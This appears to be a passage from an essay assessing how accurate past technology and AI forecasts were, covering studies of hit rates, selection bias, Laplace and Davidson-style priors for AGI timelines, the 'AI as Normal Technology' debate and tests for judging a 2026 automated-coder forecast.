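Forecasts about technology in general include many that came true. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. Their book lists one hundred innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with varied scientific backgrounds rate each one:

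1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay", a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet", something that might still happen.
4. "Oops", just wrong.
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred passed. Under this rule, a forecast can fail even when nearly all the judges think it came true. If seven judges choose "Okay" (2) and one chooses "Not Yet" (3), the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails.

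Albright also divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. The judges gave some of their best ratings to "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst. Albright thinks steady trends, such as the falling cost of computing, made computers and communication easier to predict.

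Whether 45% is good depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean they expected 90–95 of the hundred to happen. He supports this reading with a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 1:5 and 5:1. Odds of 5:1 correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have considered the hundred more likely than that.

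If Muehlhauser is right, Kahn and Wiener were extremely overconfident, since fewer than half of their near-certainties came true. They would still have been overconfident if "great likelihood" meant only 65%. But nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations, so we can't know whether Kahn and Wiener were worse than their contemporaries.

### Four hundred long-range forecasts

In 2018 Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, scored a larger and more varied sample for Open Philanthropy. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), her team extracted 769 forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*. The team discarded eight as too vague and established what had happened for 435 of the rest.

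A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within a margin of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. If a forecast made in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

| Subject | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
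| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |

Technology forecasts were about average, and economic forecasts did not compare well. The percentages count forecasts that came true close to the predicted date, not all those that had come true by then. If a forecast looked ten years ahead, an invention that arrived five years early counts as a failure, as does one that arrived five years late.

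The success rate was 34% for forecasts of exactly ten years, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. The rate held steady even though the errors, measured in years, grew with distance, because the rule allows longer forecasts more room for error. A 10-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as a success, and a 30-year forecast can miss by nine. In an earlier study of 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, the same firm found that those looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones.

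Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Extrapolating numerical trends had a success rate of 48%, and asking experts had a rate of 16%. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, which covered different subjects from the other forecasts, so the lower rate may be due to the report rather than the method.

The largest uncertainty comes from the 326 usable forecasts that the team did not manage to check. The overall success rate would be 20% if all of them failed and 63% if all succeeded. Neither extreme is plausible, but the unchecked forecasts may have failed more often than the checked ones, because forecasts about things that someone measures, such as population, are easier to check and perhaps easier to get right. Open Philanthropy also picked the documents partly for their analytical rigour, so less careful forecasters probably did worse.

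Mullins's team checked 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* and judged 12 successful, or 37.5%. This is fairly close to Albright's 45%, considering that the two used different rules and selections from the book.

### Professional futurists

*Futurist predictions*, by the programmer Dan Luu, reports much lower figures. To avoid choosing his own targets, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were old enough to judge. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% in the half of a 1997 book that Luu read, the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10%, and Kurzweil got 7% on a list of predictions from Wikipedia. Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil 42% on a different list.

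Luu blames failed forecasts on a habit of applying one big idea to everything. Dixon, for instance, saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was right about the price, but people had no use for the extra lines.

For contrast, Luu added some forecasters he remembered as good. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%. Luu concludes that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes. He admits that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. This is a serious problem, because he already knew they had done well. A hit rate also means little by itself. Caplan mostly bets against other people's bold predictions, and anyone can score highly by predicting only that unlikely things won't happen.

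An older study casts doubt on Luu's view of expertise. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject made no difference. People were also worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself. Wise did not pick his forecasters for their success, so his result deserves more weight than Luu's, although today's specialists may have better data than those of 1900.

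| Study | Sample | What counted as a hit | Hit rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under 50% | Counts some unfinished cases |
| Albright | 100 innovations from one book | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% | No other forecasts to compare with |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the time ahead | 37% | Many forecasts left unchecked |
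| Luu | Well-known futurists | One reader's strict judgment | 3–10% for those with a score | A single judge |

### How selection distorts the record

Excluding Luu's futurists, the samples have hit rates between about a third and a half, though their rules differ. Collections of famous quotations give a much worse impression. Muehlhauser cites a forecast of the kind that people forget. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military value until 1980. He expected people and computers to work together for about 15 years before then, but added that this period "may be 10 or 500".

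Vague forecasts raise the measured success rate when the judge is lenient. Kahn and Wiener predicted "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any exercise class would satisfy, and Albright's judges disagreed about this forecast more than about most. Strict judges tend to leave such forecasts out. Luu could not score John Naisbitt, who wrote the bestseller *Megatrends*, because Naisbitt's forecasts were too vague, though Luu thought his general picture of the future was better than most.

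When doubters stay silent, as happened with the early AI forecasts, the published record can be badly distorted. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 20 of them expect human-level AI within 20 years. If half of these optimists publish their view and only one in twenty of the others does, there will be ten optimistic forecasts and four cautious ones. A reader would think 71% of the field was optimistic, when the true share is 20%.

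Public predictions of human-level AI were probably biased toward early dates, though only modestly, and the bias was largest when the field was young. The six public predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' collection all expected human-level AI in less than 30 years. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, which had about ten times as many respondents, the median answer was 50 years. The survey apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50, so the real median may have been lower. AI Impacts also compared seven later surveys with public statements by similar people. Three of the surveys gave dates that were later by 7, 11 and 23 years, and the other four gave dates that were about the same or slightly earlier.

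Collecting only forecasts with dates causes a further distortion. Some of the original 257 statements claimed that AI was impossible. These gave no date, so the 95 dated forecasts exclude the most pessimistic people in the debate.

### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Some pessimistic forecasts have also been badly wrong. In October 1903 The New York Times suggested that it might take one to ten million years to develop a flying machine that would really fly. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran in 1942. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, which used far more energy than it released, but he did not foresee the chain reaction.

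Experts have also failed to notice technology that already existed. In 1956 Howard Aiken, who had built some of the first large computers at Harvard, said he would be amazed if a machine designed to solve differential equations also suited a department store's billing, although companies were already running their payrolls on computers. Mullins found a similar case in the 1964 RAND report, whose experts expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. However, Mullins's team suspected that they had misunderstood the experts.

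Some of these quotations are as doubtful as the one Life attributed to Minsky. Armstrong and Sotala open a chapter with a Boeing engineer's remark that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the Boeing 247, which held ten people. They give neither his name nor a source, so until someone finds a source, the remark is a poor example of failed pessimism.

Famous errors can't show whether pessimists are wrong more often than optimists, but two of the samples provide some evidence. Wise found that predictions of no change were as accurate as predictions of change. Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. But she could compare dates only for events that have happened, so the worst cases of optimism, such as something forecast for 1985 that still doesn't exist, are missing.

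In 1963 Shannon warned that forecasts were usually "far too conservative", because people assume straight-line progress while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. He wrote that people predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane. The futurists Luu reviewed mostly made the opposite mistake and assumed that exponential growth would continue in almost everything.

The physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that earlier futurists had underestimated how quickly space travel would develop. Around 1980 he overcorrected for their error by predicting that there would be many space colonies by about 2010, but there are still none in 2026.

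## How far past failures should change forecasts of transformative AI

The record of missed dates leads many people to a simple argument, which Muehlhauser set out to test in 2016:

1. Since the 1950s, people have forecast human-level AI within a few decades, and every such forecast that has come due was wrong.
2. Today's forecasts resemble the earlier ones.
3. Therefore today's forecasts are probably wrong too, and transformative AI is a long way off.

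Past failures are a reason to distrust new forecasts of transformative AI, but they don't show that it won't arrive, just as a smoke alarm that goes off every evening is useless but doesn't show that the house isn't on fire.

The first premise is true, but in 1996 it would have been just as true of computer chess. The failures also cluster in time. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and expectations changed afterwards, as John McCarthy's did. According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and that it would take five to 500 years.

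### What bad forecasts prove

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. You multiply your starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose you give human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, or odds of 1:4. You then hear leading researchers confidently predict that it will. The table uses invented numbers to show what your estimate should be afterwards.

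| What the forecasters are like | Chance of confident predictions if AI is near | Chance if AI is far off | Your new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know something | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| They always talk this way | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| They are most confident when AI is far off | 40% | 80% | 11% |

People who cite the failed forecasts usually believe that researchers always make confident predictions, whether or not AI is near. If so, the predictions aren't evidence either way, and an estimate of 20% should stay at 20%. They would be a reason to expect AI later only if researchers were more likely to make them when AI is far off.

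That last possibility has some merit. Researchers in 1957 were confident partly because they had not yet run into the hard problems, and they became more cautious as they learned. But inexperience doesn't explain the confidence of 2026 well, because researchers have now been running into those problems for seventy years.

The historical record can supply only one of the two chances in each row, which is how often people made confident predictions when AI was far off. Nobody has yet observed how they talk when it is near. Even so, a high rate of false alarms limits how much a prediction can raise a forecast. If researchers make confident predictions 80% of the time when AI is far off, hearing one can multiply your odds that it is near by at most 100/80, or 1.25. That would raise a 20% probability to about 24%.

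A forecaster's confidence therefore deserves little weight, but the evidence behind the forecast has to be judged separately. A measured trend is no less informative because a forecaster in 1960 guessed wrong without one.

Past failures don't give forecasters a standard factor for correcting today's dates. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he said, and applying that factor would turn a five-year forecast into twenty years. But nobody can measure the factor for human-level AI until it arrives, and Mullins found that long-range forecasts of events that did happen were as likely to be too late as too early.

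### What seventy years without success prove

Researchers have tried to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not succeeded. This is evidence about how hard the task is, regardless of what anyone predicted.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same every day, and that every value of that chance is equally plausible before the first day. For something that has failed to happen n times, his rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next try. This is the same as pretending you had seen one success and one failure before you started counting.

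After seventy failed years, the chance of human-level AI in the next year is 1/72. The chance of failure in all of the next ten years is the product of each year's chance of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

But the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Hardly any ambitious research project is that easy. The answer also depends on how long each try is assumed to last, which is an arbitrary choice. If a try lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first ten years is 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99%.

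In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) proposes a better starting point. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who has been in isolation since 1956 and receives one report a year on how much effort has gone into AI and whether anybody has built AGI.

Davidson replaces Laplace's first-year chance of 1/2 with a much smaller one. His central estimate is 1/300, which is like having already seen one success and 299 failures. If the first-year chance is 1/N and n years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1).

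| First-year chance | Chance for the next ten years, before any failures | The same, after seventy failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

If the first-year chance of AGI is 1 in 300, 70 years of failure lower the chance of success within ten years by only about a fifth, because the calculation adds 70 real failures to 299 imaginary ones. Someone who thought from the start that AGI would be hard should not be surprised that it hasn't arrived after 70 years. The failures matter a great deal under Laplace's rule, but only because its starting assumption was far too optimistic.

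A very low forecast therefore can't come from the record of failure alone. To reach 0.9% for the next ten years by this method, you must have thought in 1956 that AGI had only an even chance of arriving within about a thousand years.

Davidson bases his first-year chance on four comparisons:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because he chose successes, he lowers the chance for AGI to 25% within 100 years, which gives 1/300. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50.
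- Developments that transformed work and society. He assumes that history contains two, which suggests a figure below 1/130.
- Ambitious technologies that researchers are trying to build now. If he gave each of these a high yearly chance, he would have to expect several revolutions a decade. This suggests a figure below 1/100.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures. About one open conjecture in 170 is solved each year. These are the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

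He calls all four arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

Even if attempts to automate work before 1956 count as failures to build AGI, they lower the forecast only slightly when years are weighted by technological progress, because technology barely changed in most of those years. With Davidson's weighting, the 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones, and the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, falls from about 4% to about 3%. If every year since 5000 BC counted equally, the chance would fall to 0.2%.

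Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort for recent decades. In another version, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as one try. If a field's total grows by 4.3% a year, the long-run growth rate of American research effort, it gets about four tries a year. At 11%, roughly his estimate for AI, it gets about ten. He sets the chance per try so that a field growing at 4.3% would get the same forecast as in the calendar-year version. AI's faster growth then raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

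Using the computation in the largest training run instead gives 15%. Part of this increase comes from giving half the weight to versions that start counting only when developers could afford about as much computation as a brain uses, which leaves out most of the early failures. Davidson's combined estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

The computation used in training has since grown faster than in his cautious scenario, in which the largest training run in 2036 would use about 2,000 times as much as GPT-3 used in 2020. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. If so, developers made more than half of that scenario's sixteen years of tries in three years.

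A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to Davidson's model, calls the model useless because a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Davidson admits that a constant chance per try is unrealistic. He tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, while keeping a 25% chance of success in the first century. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The model's structure therefore matters less than the commenter suggests, but the objection to the starting probability is harder to answer because nobody can observe that probability.

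The model also leaves out how capable AI already is, and Davidson acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 50% would require evidence about 11 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't.

### What to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with the present. Failed AI forecasts are one possible class, and they mainly show how far to trust forecasters. General-purpose technologies such as electricity show how quickly an invention changes an economy, and measured trends show how quickly AI is improving. A forecaster can easily go wrong by using one of these kinds of evidence to answer a question that calls for another.

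The best case for caution uses electricity, not failed forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", and clarified it in a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI to have profound effects, but slowly, because a new capability has to pass through four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives an example of each:

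1. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters learn to use it, for instance by making simple apps.
4. Society adapts, perhaps to software that is extremely personalised.

Every stage has its own speed limits. Users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas institutions may hardly change at all. Air traffic control, Narayanan and Kapoor's example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are now obvious, and a better AI model wouldn't fix that.

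On this view, the effects of AI will be gradual even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled to gain supporters when the launch of GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, since they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. They add that they shouldn't lose supporters if a breakthrough comes tomorrow. Their position is consistent, but it means that evidence for or against it has to come mostly from how people use AI.

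The journalist Derek Thompson cites some of that evidence, including the rising employment and pay of radiologists. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end without supervision. Chollet's test would detect a large change only very late. If software handled 95 of every 100 calls to a support desk and people took the other five, most of the staff might be gone, but the job would still not be fully automated.

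Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence in "What 2026 looks like", an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. Many other forecasters expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say has not materialised, and few expected people to form attachments to chatbots. One essay is a small sample, but Wise found the same pattern in forecasts from 1890 to 1940. Forecasts of transformative AI deserve more suspicion than forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because they depend on predicting social effects as well as capabilities.

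A reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity could not redesign the factories that adopted it, whereas an AI system that can do most office work could help a company reorganise to use it, by rewriting old software or training staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. They are clearly right about hospitals and air traffic control. They are less convincing about a new company with no old habits to change, and least convincing about AI research, where the people who build the technology are also its first users.

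There are three main reasons to think that the present differs from earlier periods of excitement:

- Measurement. Simon generalised from a handful of programs, whereas forecasters in 2026 have years of test results, though mostly on neat tasks.
- Money. Investment alone is poor evidence, as the 1980s showed, but AI companies now also have large revenues.
- AI that speeds up AI research. No expert system made it much easier to build the next one. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic suggests that language models do, although outsiders cannot check it properly.

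In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called his framework "correct and useful unless/until there's a discontinuity" and said he was not worried about AI improving itself. METR's report, which came four months later, described a doubling of speed at one company. This evidence should make him less sure that there won't be a discontinuity, though the doubling is not yet one itself.

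Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a mixture of their view and that of *AI 2027* may be inconsistent. The warning is fair for anyone writing a single story about the future, but a forecaster who doesn't know which view is right can still divide her probability between them, as a doctor does with two possible diagnoses.

A forecaster might think there is a 40% chance that the measured trends will continue and carry over to messy work. She gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within ten years if they do, and falls back on 5% if they don't. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5%, or 31%.

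The past failures bear mainly on her 40%. Theorem provers, expert systems and early self-driving cars all did well on the part of a problem that their builders had demonstrated, but the rest turned out to be much harder. If she halves the 40% for this reason, her overall probability falls to 18%. If she cuts it to 10%, the overall probability falls to about 12%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a reasonable size for the adjustment. The record can lower a forecast a good deal without making AGI within ten years a remote possibility.

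### Deciding without a confident date

Whether 18% or 31% is correct may not matter for a particular decision. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion over ten years on testing AI models, defending computer networks and planning for job losses. It expects this to save $20 billion if AGI arrives in that time and nothing if it doesn't. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 1/20, or 5%, so the government should go ahead at 12%, 18% or 31%. If the programme cost $10 billion and still saved $20 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%.

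Actions that are hard to reverse require even more confidence. If a shortage of radiologists does three times as much harm as a surplus, hospitals should stop training them only if they are more than 75% sure that software will take over the job in time. Hinton's confidence about image recognition did not justify being that sure about the whole job.

False alarms do harm beyond the money spent on preparing for them. After the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, governments cut useful research along with the overhyped projects. People who have heard too many warnings also stop listening. Giving a probability with each warning helps, because people then know how often to expect such warnings to be wrong.

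Preparing too late is harmful because some measures, such as training specialists, passing laws and replacing old computer systems, take years and cannot be rushed. The range of dates in a forecast therefore matters as well as its central date.

Even a forecast as wide as McCarthy's "five to 500 years" can guide a decision. If we read it as spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 5 to 50 years was as likely as 50 to 500, he gave AI a 15% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance by 2027. A forecaster in 1977 who was certain that AI would take 45 to 55 years would have had roughly the same central date but, unlike McCarthy, no reason to start preparing at once, having ruled out the first ten years.

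Past overconfidence is a good reason to use a wider range of dates. A wider range gives more probability to very late dates, and usually to early ones too. The failed forecasts can therefore strengthen the case for cheap preparation and weaken the case for expensive plans that depend on one date.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to effects nobody foresaw. They and the *AI 2027* team are working on a joint statement of what they agree on. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, but for the opposite reason: AI is so unusual that it is dangerous to slow down defences while adversaries speed up. Resilience is sensible on either view, as long as change is slow enough to leave time to react.

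### Judging a forecast from 2026

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that people should generally assume that predicted dates for AI contain little useful information. But they also proposed ways to tell better forecasts from worse ones, and Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast of an automated coder is a good case to try them on. In that forecast, the speed-up that AI gives programmers rises from 2 times to 20 times by spring 2028.

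Armstrong and colleagues would begin by looking for a claim that could turn out false. Kokotajlo defines an automated coder by what a company would rather give up, but no company is likely to face that choice. His assumptions do imply speed-ups that someone could try to measure, of 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028. If the speed-up is still close to 2x next summer, there will be good reason to doubt the forecast long before its deadline.

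The next step is to look for hidden assumptions. Kokotajlo's starting value is an obvious weak point, since estimates of the current speed-up differ widely. He also assumes that a 20-fold speed-up is enough for a company to prefer AI to all its engineers, and that growth won't slow as the easier parts of programming run out.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend that nobody can fully explain by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, passes this test because it survived several changes of technology and depended on many engineers in many places. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time does much worse because it is based on a short period and a few companies. One cancelled data centre programme or a long pause in training could have changed it.

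They also ask whether the problem takes grind or insight. Enough work and money will solve a grind problem, as with Moore's law, and people can predict progress on it fairly well. Insight requires a new idea, and it is much harder to predict when that will come. Their example of insight was the Riemann Hypothesis, whose reported proof in November 2026 probably came sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected. Kokotajlo treats the automated coder as grind. If AI needs a new idea before it can be trusted with long projects that nobody checks, his date is too early, unless AI also finds the idea.

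Experts tend to judge best on tasks that they do repeatedly, that can be broken into parts, and that give quick feedback. AI forecasting had almost none of these advantages in 2014. Kokotajlo is better placed because his model has separate parts that others can change, and his group publishes frequent updates and grades its old predictions. The grading would be more convincing if outsiders did it, because forecasters can be generous when they grade themselves, as Kurzweil was.

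Armstrong and colleagues' last check is to imagine that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, had made the forecast. Kokotajlo's arithmetic would be just as good coming from the archbishop, but the choice of 2 for the current speed-up would be less believable, so readers are relying on Kokotajlo's judgement for that number.

This number also most needs an independent measurement, which is hard to get because METR's trials require developers willing to do some of their work without AI.
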